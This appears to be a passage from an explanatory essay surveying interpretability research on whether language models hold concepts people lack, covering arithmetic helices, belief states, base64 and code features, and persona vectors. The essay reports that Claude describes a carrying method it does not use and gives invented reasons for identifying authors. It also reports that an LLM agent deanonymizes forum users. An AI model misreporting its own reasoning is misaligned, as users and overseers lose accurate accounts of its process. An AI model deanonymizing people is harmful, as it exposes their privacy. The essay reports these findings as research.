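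These huge entries dominate the vector's length, so normalisation shrinks everything else to almost nothing. The first token's vector then looks nearly the same in every text. The model has in effect learned to produce a constant, which heads can easily detect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that massive activations don't form at all if designers build suitable constants into the attention layers.

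Sinks can exist without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the type of normalisation in their model, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but sinks remained almost as common and predictions were just as good. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* concludes that the causal link between the two depends on the architecture.

The inheritance argument doesn't explain attention sinks or massive activations, because the people who wrote the text had no concepts that correspond to them. They also aren't needed for low loss, since models with a slightly different design predict text equally well without them. But they are poor examples of non-human concepts, because a typical sink lets an attention head add nothing.

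### Features that raise the probability of a word

An output feature is best described by its effect on the next-token probabilities. Some output features favour a single word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives output features labels that begin with "say", such as "say a capital city" and "say Austin" for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A feature for Texas would represent something the prompt implies, while a "say Austin" feature makes a particular answer more likely and could be active after otherwise unrelated sentences where "Austin" would be a good next word.

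*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates these roles in Gemma 2 models. It applies the output matrix to a feature's direction to find the tokens that the direction favours. A feature has a high input score if it is active on those tokens when they appear in the text, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the model write them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended topic. A label based on the texts where a feature is active can therefore be correct about what the feature detects but misleading about how it affects the model's output.

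Alphabet latents are also output features, but they favour or suppress a whole group of tokens. They concern the first letter of the next token, whereas the first-letter latents used to study absorption concern the current one. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents in Gemma's last layer, of which 21 were dense. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Other alphabet latents had narrower targets, such as tokens beginning with "br", and were active on fewer than 1% of tokens.

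People seldom choose a word by its first letter, except in poetry or word games. But a language model has to divide probability among thousands of tokens, and adjusting many similar ones together may be convenient. The model seems to use the first letter, a category people already have, for this less familiar purpose.

In Gemma 2 2B, the kinds of dense latents change from the early layers to the late ones. Most latents for word class and for position in a sentence or paragraph are in the early layers. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and latents for letters and confidence appear near the end. The directions that dense latents cover are similar across layers 0 to 4 and across layers 10 to 22, then change sharply in the last few layers, where the number of dense latents also rises. This shift from structure to meaning to output is plausible for a network that has to process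 text before predicting more of it, but Sun and colleagues mapped it in only one small model.

They explained less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy combinations of ordinary features, or mixtures of several dense signals that the SAE did not separate. Others may track something simple that nobody tested for.

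## Numbers and the statistics of sequences

Sums are useful for comparing models with people because people have a standard method for them. Many other patterns in token sequences have neither a standard method nor a name. A model may encode a familiar quantity in an unfamiliar way, as Claude does with the number of characters in a line. It may also blend familiar quantities that people usually keep separate, or track a statistic that has no everyday name. Blending quantities is evidence mainly against the structure claim. Tracking an unnamed statistic is evidence against completeness on the narrower readings of "human concept".

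### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights complete sums such as "36+59=". In each model, the vector for a number has one part that grows steadily with the number and other parts that repeat. They describe it as

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

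where C is a fitted matrix. Each cosine and sine together place the number on a circle, and T is the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 all fall on the same spot, so the position gives the last digit. A circle combined with a steadily rising line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

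| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

With period 10, each step is 36°, so the number 36 sits at 6 × 36° = 216° and 59 at 9 × 36° = 324°. The total is 540°, or one and a half turns, which leaves 180°, the place for numbers ending in 5. The circle with period 100 is enough in principle to give the answer, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could give the wrong number. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours clearly, but 85 and 95 fall at the same point on them.

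The network stores cosines and sines, not angles, so it has to compute something like cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In GPT-J, one of the three models, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into token scores.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, replaced the model's vector for it with the helix fitted to the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the original number's full vector and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But for multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the same number of principal components, so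 the vectors probably also contain other information about numbers.

This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but weaker evidence that it follows a single algorithm. An earlier study that Kantamneni and Tegmark cite concluded that models add with many rules of thumb, each in its own neurons. The two descriptions may be compatible, since neurons that each respond to a few sums could together carry out the rotation.

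Few people would think of adding numbers by rotating around circles, but the circles' periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit the way people write numbers in base ten. A model trained on text with numbers in base twelve would probably learn circles with different periods.

### The method Claude uses and the method it describes

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a sum like 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. According to a review of their work, one feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table.

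Together, the two paths can determine the answer. If the rough estimate is 92, the nearest number that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and it needs no separate step for carrying.

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described this method. The training text contains many sums and many explanations of addition, and a model can learn to predict both without using the explained method to get the answers, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds.

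People commonly estimate totals and remember that 6 and 9 make 15, but they rarely combine the two like this. Claude may also add differently in other cases. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their examples come from those successes.

### Weekdays in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. At many layers, the days formed a circle when their vectors were plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, and so did the months. A circle suits a calendar that repeats, but it was unexpected for anyone who thought that each concept has a single direction. GPT-2 also had the circles, but it could hardly answer the questions.

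*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. For "six months after August", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into unrelated sums, it gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

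In Llama, the same 28 neurons in one layer added months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers later. People also sometimes number the months to count them, so Llama's method is arguably more human than moving around a circle of twelve months.

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between Monday and Tuesday on the circle represents the hours between them. Mentioning a time of day moved Llama's vector for the day by at most 6.3° round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while an equally large push off the circle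 changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence gave two possible days, the vector usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre as the doubt increased, so the gaps between days didn't represent doubt either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

This affects how to count a model's concepts. A smooth curve through seven points contains infinitely many positions, but a position the model never uses isn't an extra concept that people have no word for. The curve for character counts has better support, because it runs through 150 measured averages.

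### Numbers that look alike

Two numbers can be close in value but have different digits, like 199 and 200, or share most of their digits but be far apart in value, like 100 and 200. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested which kind of similarity affects language models' judgments. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8b, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

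The researchers then tried to reproduce the ratings from two distances. Leaving out a small correction for zero, the numerical distance is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This formula comes from psychology and reflects how people represent larger numbers less precisely. The other measure, edit distance, counts the fewest digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other.

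| Pair | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.5 | 1 |

On average across the models, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and both together 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers close in value often share digits.

Labeling the digits as a number or as text changed the blend but didn't remove it. When the prompt wrapped each number in "int()", which marks a whole number in some programming languages, edit distance alone still explained about 16% of the variation. With "str()", which marks a piece of text, it explained 31%.

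Each number in the experiment was a single token, so shared tokens can't explain the effect. The models must have learned which digits the tokens stand for. Knowing the digits helps them predict text, because "911" may be a quantity in one text and a telephone number in another.

Mixing similarity in appearance with similarity in value can cause mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues asked models for a compound at a concentration of 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685, which looks more like 785, and 791, which is closer in value. In questions like this, Llama-3.1-8b chose the tube with the similar-looking number 37% of the time, and 47% of the time when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o, the figures were only 0.02% and 0.41%. A model can therefore mix the two kinds of similarity in its ratings and still almost always choose by value when a task requires it.

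Marjieh and colleagues didn't collect ratings from people for comparison. It seems unlikely that people asked to compare two quantities would give the digits this much weight, although they can notice that 785 and 685 look alike, and prices like 1.99 are meant to exploit the effect of digits on shoppers. If they wouldn't, the models have the human concept of number but organise numbers differently, which is evidence for containment and against the structure claim. The blend has no common name, but a weighted sum of two familiar distances describes it fairly well.

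### Guessing a hidden state

Some sequences are best predicted with quantities that have no everyday name. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The transformers received only the tokens.

Their simplest example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can't tell which state the process is in, but can give each state a probability. These probabilities make up the belief state. After each token, the reader multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit that token, moves the result to the following state, and rescales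 the numbers to add up to 1.

| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the first token was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or a random bit, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, and a random bit always follows it.

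The reader should expect 0 and 1 equally both before any tokens and after "1, 0", but the belief states differ, which changes what the reader should predict one step later. If the next token is 0, a reader who had already seen "1, 0" knows that a 1 must follow, while a reader who had seen nothing before that 0 should give a 1 a probability of only 2/3. Someone who remembered only the next-token probabilities could not tell these two cases apart.

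Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For Mess3, another three-state process, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3, and a linear probe found the same fractal in the final layer. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and retrained the probe, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

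The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that in Mess3 a linear map converts next-token probabilities into belief states. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore show the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem. It uses a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The probe had to combine activations from all the layers because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

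Low loss doesn't force a network to represent belief states in this linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that intermediate layers of transformers trained on Mess3 contain a fractal that doesn't match the belief states.

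Still, the trained networks learned to track hidden causes even though no person wrote the sequences and there were no human concepts to inherit.

### From toy sequences towards ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models already trained on ordinary data. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. After enough letters, the language models predicted most of the processes well, and the best linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different belief state, the language models' predictions shifted accordingly. Inserting random belief states didn't have this effect.

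Part of the shift may come from next-token probabilities, which belief states include. Sequences of random letters are also very different from prose. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of Beliefs* that language models represent their estimates of a mean and a spread on curved surfaces, but this task is also narrow.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. He had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time, chosen so that their influence would be hard to notice. He placed the directions on an imaginary ring, and each token had a 95% chance of keeping the same direction and a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a small transformer on the documents alone.

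A probe on the new model identified the current direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the process fully was right 76% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe recovered the full belief state less well, with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score doesn't depend on having learned the ring.

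The models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight directions. In the first model, the average activations for the directions partly followed a circle, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The control model's activations did not favor the true order. The order in which things follow one another in text can therefore be enough to produce a circle, even for eight things that no person would group together. This may also be part of why weekdays form a circle.

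Jerpelea's study is a single experiment with a small model and text generated by another model. Nobody knows the full set of hidden variables in human-written text, so there is no ideal observer to compare a model with.

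## Code, markup and encoded text

The "human text" used to train language models includes source code, HTML (the markup behind web pages), LaTeX, log files, DNA sequences and data in encodings such as base64, as well as prose. People designed these formats, but software often writes the characters, and the order of letters in a DNA sequence comes from an organism. Such text is therefore a good place to look for features that no writer had in mind.

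### What base64 looks like

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as a picture, with 64 common characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". A computer normally stores each character of "Hi!" as eight bits. Base64 regroups these 24 bits into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which stands for one character:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Text | H, i, ! |
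| Eight bits each | 01001000 01101001 00100001 |
| Six bits each | 010010 000110 100100 100001 |
| As numbers | 18, 6, 36, 33 |
| In base64 | SGkh |

If the original data are random, the lowest loss a model can expect is 24 bits for each group of four characters. But in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation, the first bit of every character is 0. A model that makes full use of this can reduce its loss to 21 bits per group. It can reduce it further by learning which characters are common. For example, source code contains many spaces, and three spaces that fill a group become "ICAg". A model can therefore lower its loss by distinguishing encoded text from other encoded data.

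### How one base64 latent became three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration of SAEs at Anthropic. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting.

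In the dictionary with three such latents, one was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raised the scores of largely the same tokens, but the digit latent raised the scores of digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokenizer, which merges an adjacent 8 and 9 into the single token "89". Another digit therefore shouldn't follow the single-digit token "8", and this pattern helps a model predict the next token even in a random string.

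The remaining latent had no obvious pattern. The first clue was that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. When the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most, they found stretches of readable ASCII text. They found none when they decoded the top examples for the letter and digit latents. They hadn't expected a model to distinguish kinds of base64, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for this distinction.

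Bricken and colleagues found a close match to the letter latent in a second transformer, trained from a different random start. The two latents' activity had a correlation of 0.85. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with its weights shuffled. Apart from latents for single tokens, its latents made little sense, so the structure of the text alone doesn't explain the readable latents in the trained transformer. The evidence for the ASCII latent is weaker, because its description is based mainly on the text that activates it most strongly.

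Feature splitting also makes it hard to say how many base64 concepts the model has. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that it has many fine-grained features, which small dictionaries lump together. But they also say there may be no correct number, for instance because some features form a continuous surface. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, though few people would call these a hundred different concepts.

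The same small model had a latent for DNA, which was active on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T. The latent was also active on the end of the label "5'-", which often comes just before a sequence. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed. This shows that the model represented DNA as a distinct kind of text, but not that it had learned any biology from it.

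In the 512-latent dictionary, four latents for HTML worked in a loop. Each made certain tokens more likely, and those tokens activated the next latent. Together they could produce an opening tag, a line break, some tabs and another tag. The model can therefore follow part of HTML's grammar without one feature that represents the whole grammar.

### Errors in code

About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They found a latent that was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in English directions. In other code, it was active on division by zero, an assertion that 1 equals 2, and an attempt to add text to a number.

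The researchers then ran Claude on correct code with the latent set to three times its usual maximum, and Claude produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set the latent to a large negative value on code with the misspelled variable, Claude predicted that adding 1 and 2 would output 3, as if the bug weren't there. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the function without the bug, although this depended on the prompt's details.

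Another latent was active on functions that add. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as x + y, but not when the definition was x * y. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. When the researchers forced this latent to be active on a function that multiplied, Claude described the function as returning a sum, and for the inputs 1 and 2 it gave the output as 3 instead of 2. The name "bar" carries no information about addition, so the latent seems to track what the code does.

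The researchers chose these examples, and the names may be too neat. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns against naming latents after their strongest examples, because the weaker and more frequent activations may have little to do with the name. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a broader test on Google's Gemma 2, found that SAE directions predicted incorrect code well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 means that a detector catches every case without false alarms), but correct code with a score of only 0.50. Steering fixed 4% of the model's wrong programs and broke 15% of its right ones. A model may therefore have usable features for errors but no similarly clear feature for correctness, possibly because an error often shows up in a particular place, while a program is correct only if every part of it is.

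### Syntax and the jobs of variables

To predict code, a model also has to keep track of its structure. After "print(max(a, b", two brackets are still open, and both have to close before the statement can end. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block the line belongs to. Programmers call these quantities bracket depth and indentation. Bassi and Tomar tested both, and their results suggest that a model may track such structure without storing it on a simple curve.

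Templeton and colleagues found many latents for elements of syntax, which together resembled the syntax highlighting in a code editor. They had chosen these latents because they were active on Python. Some were also active on Java, a related language, but not on the more distant Haskell. Other latents were active at a particular position in a list, whatever the list contained. These latents track the structure of the text, although people also commonly refer to positions in a list.

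Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied eleven variable roles described by Jorma Sajaniemi, a researcher in the psychology of programming. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as a running total does. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far, such as the lowest price. Many programmers wouldn't know these names, but when professionals sorted variables on cards, their groups were broadly consistent with the roles, so by that standard the roles are sorting concepts.

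Vasson and colleagues trained probes on five models to tell variables with a given role from similar variables without it. The probes reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the best single SAE latents and 0.50 for guessing. Giving the variables neutral names made little difference. When the researchers edited programs so that a variable lost its role, the probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. A classifier that used only patterns of characters in the code did so 75% of the time. But at their normal cutoff, the probes still assigned the role to about 70% of the edited variables. The probes evidently detect something about the role, but also rely on what code with that role usually looks like.

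Some of the latents were active on both code and prose. One in Gemma 3 4B was active on code that updated the smallest value found so far, and on a sentence about finding "the lowest fares all on one site". It seems to respond to extremes in general, which is broader than the role. Another was active on loop counters and on a sentence about counting for "the i'th color". Templeton and colleagues similarly found that code with security flaws and prose about them could activate the same latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

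The intervention evidence for variable roles is weak. In one example that Vasson and colleagues picked out, strengthening a latent turned a function that returned 0 into a search that passed all three tests. More often, steering changed a variable's role but broke the program. Role changes that left the program correct were not clearly more common than with random directions. The models contain information about variable roles, but these experiments don't establish that they use these particular directions when they write working code.

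### What programming languages share

Different programming languages often express the same idea in different syntax, such as a loop over the numbers from 1 to 10 in Java and Rust. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate programs between seven languages. They applied each model's output matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to see which tokens scored highest.

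In the second half of the layers, English words and programming keywords became likely before the correct token did. For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, it had to write the two dots that mark a range of numbers in Rust. Before the dots became likely, words such as "until" and "through" became likely in the intermediate layers, though they are keywords in neither language. Kargaran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Llama 2's intermediate vectors for a comma in Python were closer to "and" than to "or" or "not". These results are good signs of a shared meaning, but the method can only express a vector in tokens from the vocabulary, which biases the results towards ideas that have an English word.

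Kargaran and colleagues also checked how often a piece of code was closer to its own translation than to any other piece. Near the end of the networks, this was true about 90% of the time on average. Shared concepts could explain this, but so could the variable names, which usually stayed the same in translation.

The results for neurons are less uniform. In Llama 3.1, the researchers could find neurons whose removal mainly hurt predictions in one language, but the search worked poorly for C# and Java, the languages most similar to the others inside the model. In CodeLlama, it worked well only for English. CodeLlama thus seems to use largely the same neurons for different programming languages, and some separate neurons for English prose.

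*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.9% of neurons in two models were language-agnostic, meaning they mattered across programming languages. Removing them reduced the models' success at writing code to zero in all five languages tested. But removing random neurons also reduced it by between 49% and 77%, so much of the damage may come from removing any neurons.

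*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examined 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs in two models from different developers. For each construct, Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever it appeared, excluding those that were also active when its keyword appeared in a comment or a variable name. Equivalent Python and Rust constructs shared neurons in six of seven pairs in one model and all seven in the other. Ranking the constructs by their share of neurons of their own gave moderately similar results in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were most distinctive around layers 17 to 19 in one model and layers 6 to 7 in the other.

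In one of the models, nine Rust keywords that deal with types and traits (descriptions of what a type can do) shared far more neurons than random groups of keywords did. The nine keywords don't look alike in code, so the grouping seems to reflect their function. But Wilam's measure is coarse, because nearly every neuron in that model's late layers counted as active, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter.

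### Designed categories and accidental ones

The features for code are mostly good evidence for the containment claim. People invented programming languages and explicitly defined their parts, so loops, types and errors are named concepts, at least among programmers. Models also, unsurprisingly, connect code with English, since many keywords are English words and programmers explain their code in comments beside it. The training text already contains the connection, so a model doesn't have to discover it from code and English separately.

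One base64 feature reflects a rule that nobody chose. A lone digit in a base64 string is followed by a letter or symbol because of how base64 combines with a tokenizer designed for other purposes. Another feature reflects the difference between encoded text and other encoded data. That difference follows from the definitions of ASCII and base64, but people don't normally sort strings by it, although someone who handled a lot of encoded text might learn to recognise "ICAg". Both distinctions count against completeness if "human concept" means a concept that people have named or use for sorting, but not if it means one that people can grasp, since either can be explained in a few sentences.

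Bricken and colleagues could explain the ASCII latent because base64 is a public standard that anyone can decode. If a latent tracked a similar pattern in an encoding they didn't recognise, its examples would look like random characters, even if the rule behind them were just as simple.

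## Authors, personas and style

Most prose, unlike a base64 string, is written by a person whose habits affect the text. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring who is writing, as in Yudkowsky's example of predicting a particular writer's misspellings.

### Inferring an author from three words

Suppose that a text comes from either a British or an American writer, each with a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after each word w:

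p(British | text, w) = p(w | British, text) × p(British | text) / p(w | text)

Here p(w | text) is the average of the probabilities that the two writers would use the word, weighted by how likely each writer is. With made-up frequencies, the text "The lorry queued" gives:

| Word | Chance from a British writer | Chance from an American writer | Writer is British | A later "colour", not "color" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
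| none yet | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| lorry | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| queued | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The last column assumes that each writer uses their own country's spelling 98% of the time. "Lorry" is eight times as likely from the British writer and "queued" three times, so the odds that the writer is British rise from even to 24 to 1. If "colour" then appears, the model's loss on the spelling is about 0.09 bits, compared with 1 bit at even odds. The same inference helps the model predict "autumn", "maths" and the order of day and month in a date.

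This is the same updating as with belief states, but here the hidden state is the author. In real text that state can change, for example when one forum user replies to another or a novelist switches speakers.

The model's probability of 0.94 is an average over two possible writers, neither of whom uses that spelling 94% of the time. People don't need this average when they write, because they already know where they come from, though someone reading an unsigned letter does something similar. Bayes' rule also doesn't require the groups to be ones that people recognise. The "British" group could be replaced by any set of documents with shared habits, such as everything written by people who once used the same forum.

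### What models infer about writers

Language models can now identify many people from what they post under a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of people.

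Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are easier to find than most. The agent also worked from summaries, so it relied mainly on facts such as someone's career and interests. The researchers say a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals but would need hours, while the agent cost $1 to $4 per profile.

Style alone may be enough for a language model to identify some writers. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage from a column, and it named her as the most likely author. She describes the tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The reasons it gave were often nonsense, such as that effective altruists famously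 love the film in her review. Piper suspects that models pick up writing habits too subtle to notice and then invent an explanation.

These tests don't measure how often Claude wrongly names Piper. When she tried messages by a friend who publishes little, Claude instead guessed Piper and another member of the same chat channel. The friends may write alike, or Claude may name Piper too often. A reader of the article suggested that Claude had learned from her earlier tests that she runs them. Giving Claude many passages by similar columnists would provide an error rate.

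Other reports are mixed. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Claude also recognised part of a 2019 book by the journalist Tom Chivers, but the book may have been in its training text. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a writer reports that Claude Opus 4.8 named them from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed. The writer adds that it failed to name them from another text, though Opus 4.7 had succeeded.

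If Claude does use cues that readers can't state, those cues needn't be non-human. People sometimes recognise a friend's writing without knowing how. A cue such as an unusual number of semicolons may also be easy to understand once someone has found it. Researchers could look for the cue by editing one habit at a time until Claude stopped recognising the writer, which would work better than asking Claude.

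Models are less reliable at inferring age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, but DeepSeek V4 matched only 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, and the weaker models usually attributed his answer to one of the adults. When the models had to estimate his age without a list of options, even Fable 5 came within a few years only 26% of the time.

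Lee chose these texts because they go against the stereotype. Formal prose often comes from older writers, so even a model that weighs the possible authors correctly will sometimes be wrong about an unusual teenager. The three models that performed at about chance reported average confidence of 73% to 88%, which is better evidence of a fault than the mistakes themselves. Three texts can't show how often such mistakes occur, but people also associate formal prose with older writers.

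Writing style seems to carry information about the demographic groups a writer belongs to. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) tested a classifier that attributes posts to known users. When the true author wasn't among the options, the classifier tended to choose someone who shared a demographic trait with that author, such as their generation.

### Traits inside the network

A model's internal state also contains some information about the writer. Some language models have a recurrent state, a set of numbers that summarises the text so far and changes with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) uses these numbers alone to predict personal characteristics of 300 authors in a synthetic dataset. The average error for age was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education were also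 more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The information could come from what the authors wrote about rather than how they wrote, and the model may not use it.

For character traits, there is evidence from interventions. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a trait such as malice or rudeness. To find one, researchers have a model write text that shows the trait and text that shows its opposite, then subtract the average activations:

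v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

They then add the vector while the model is writing:

h′ = h + c μ v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer and c sets the strength.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the vectors in copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they gave it a story. The story described Alex, a character who wants to cause harm, and then turned to what Alex does with a neighbour's lost wallet.

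Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherently. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although two random directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. These early vectors could still steer the finished assistant after all its post-training.

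Two of the four vectors, those for rudeness and humour, are closer to style than to character. The rudeness vector affected the model early in pretraining. The humour vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to jokes requiring more language skill. The first stage of post-training, which used examples of polite answers, weakened the effect of the rudeness vector but not of the other three.

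They conclude that pretraining creates these traits and post-training only strengthens or weakens them. The claim about post-training may be too simple. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model respond more to assigned personas overall but less to a particular attribute.

### The persona selection model

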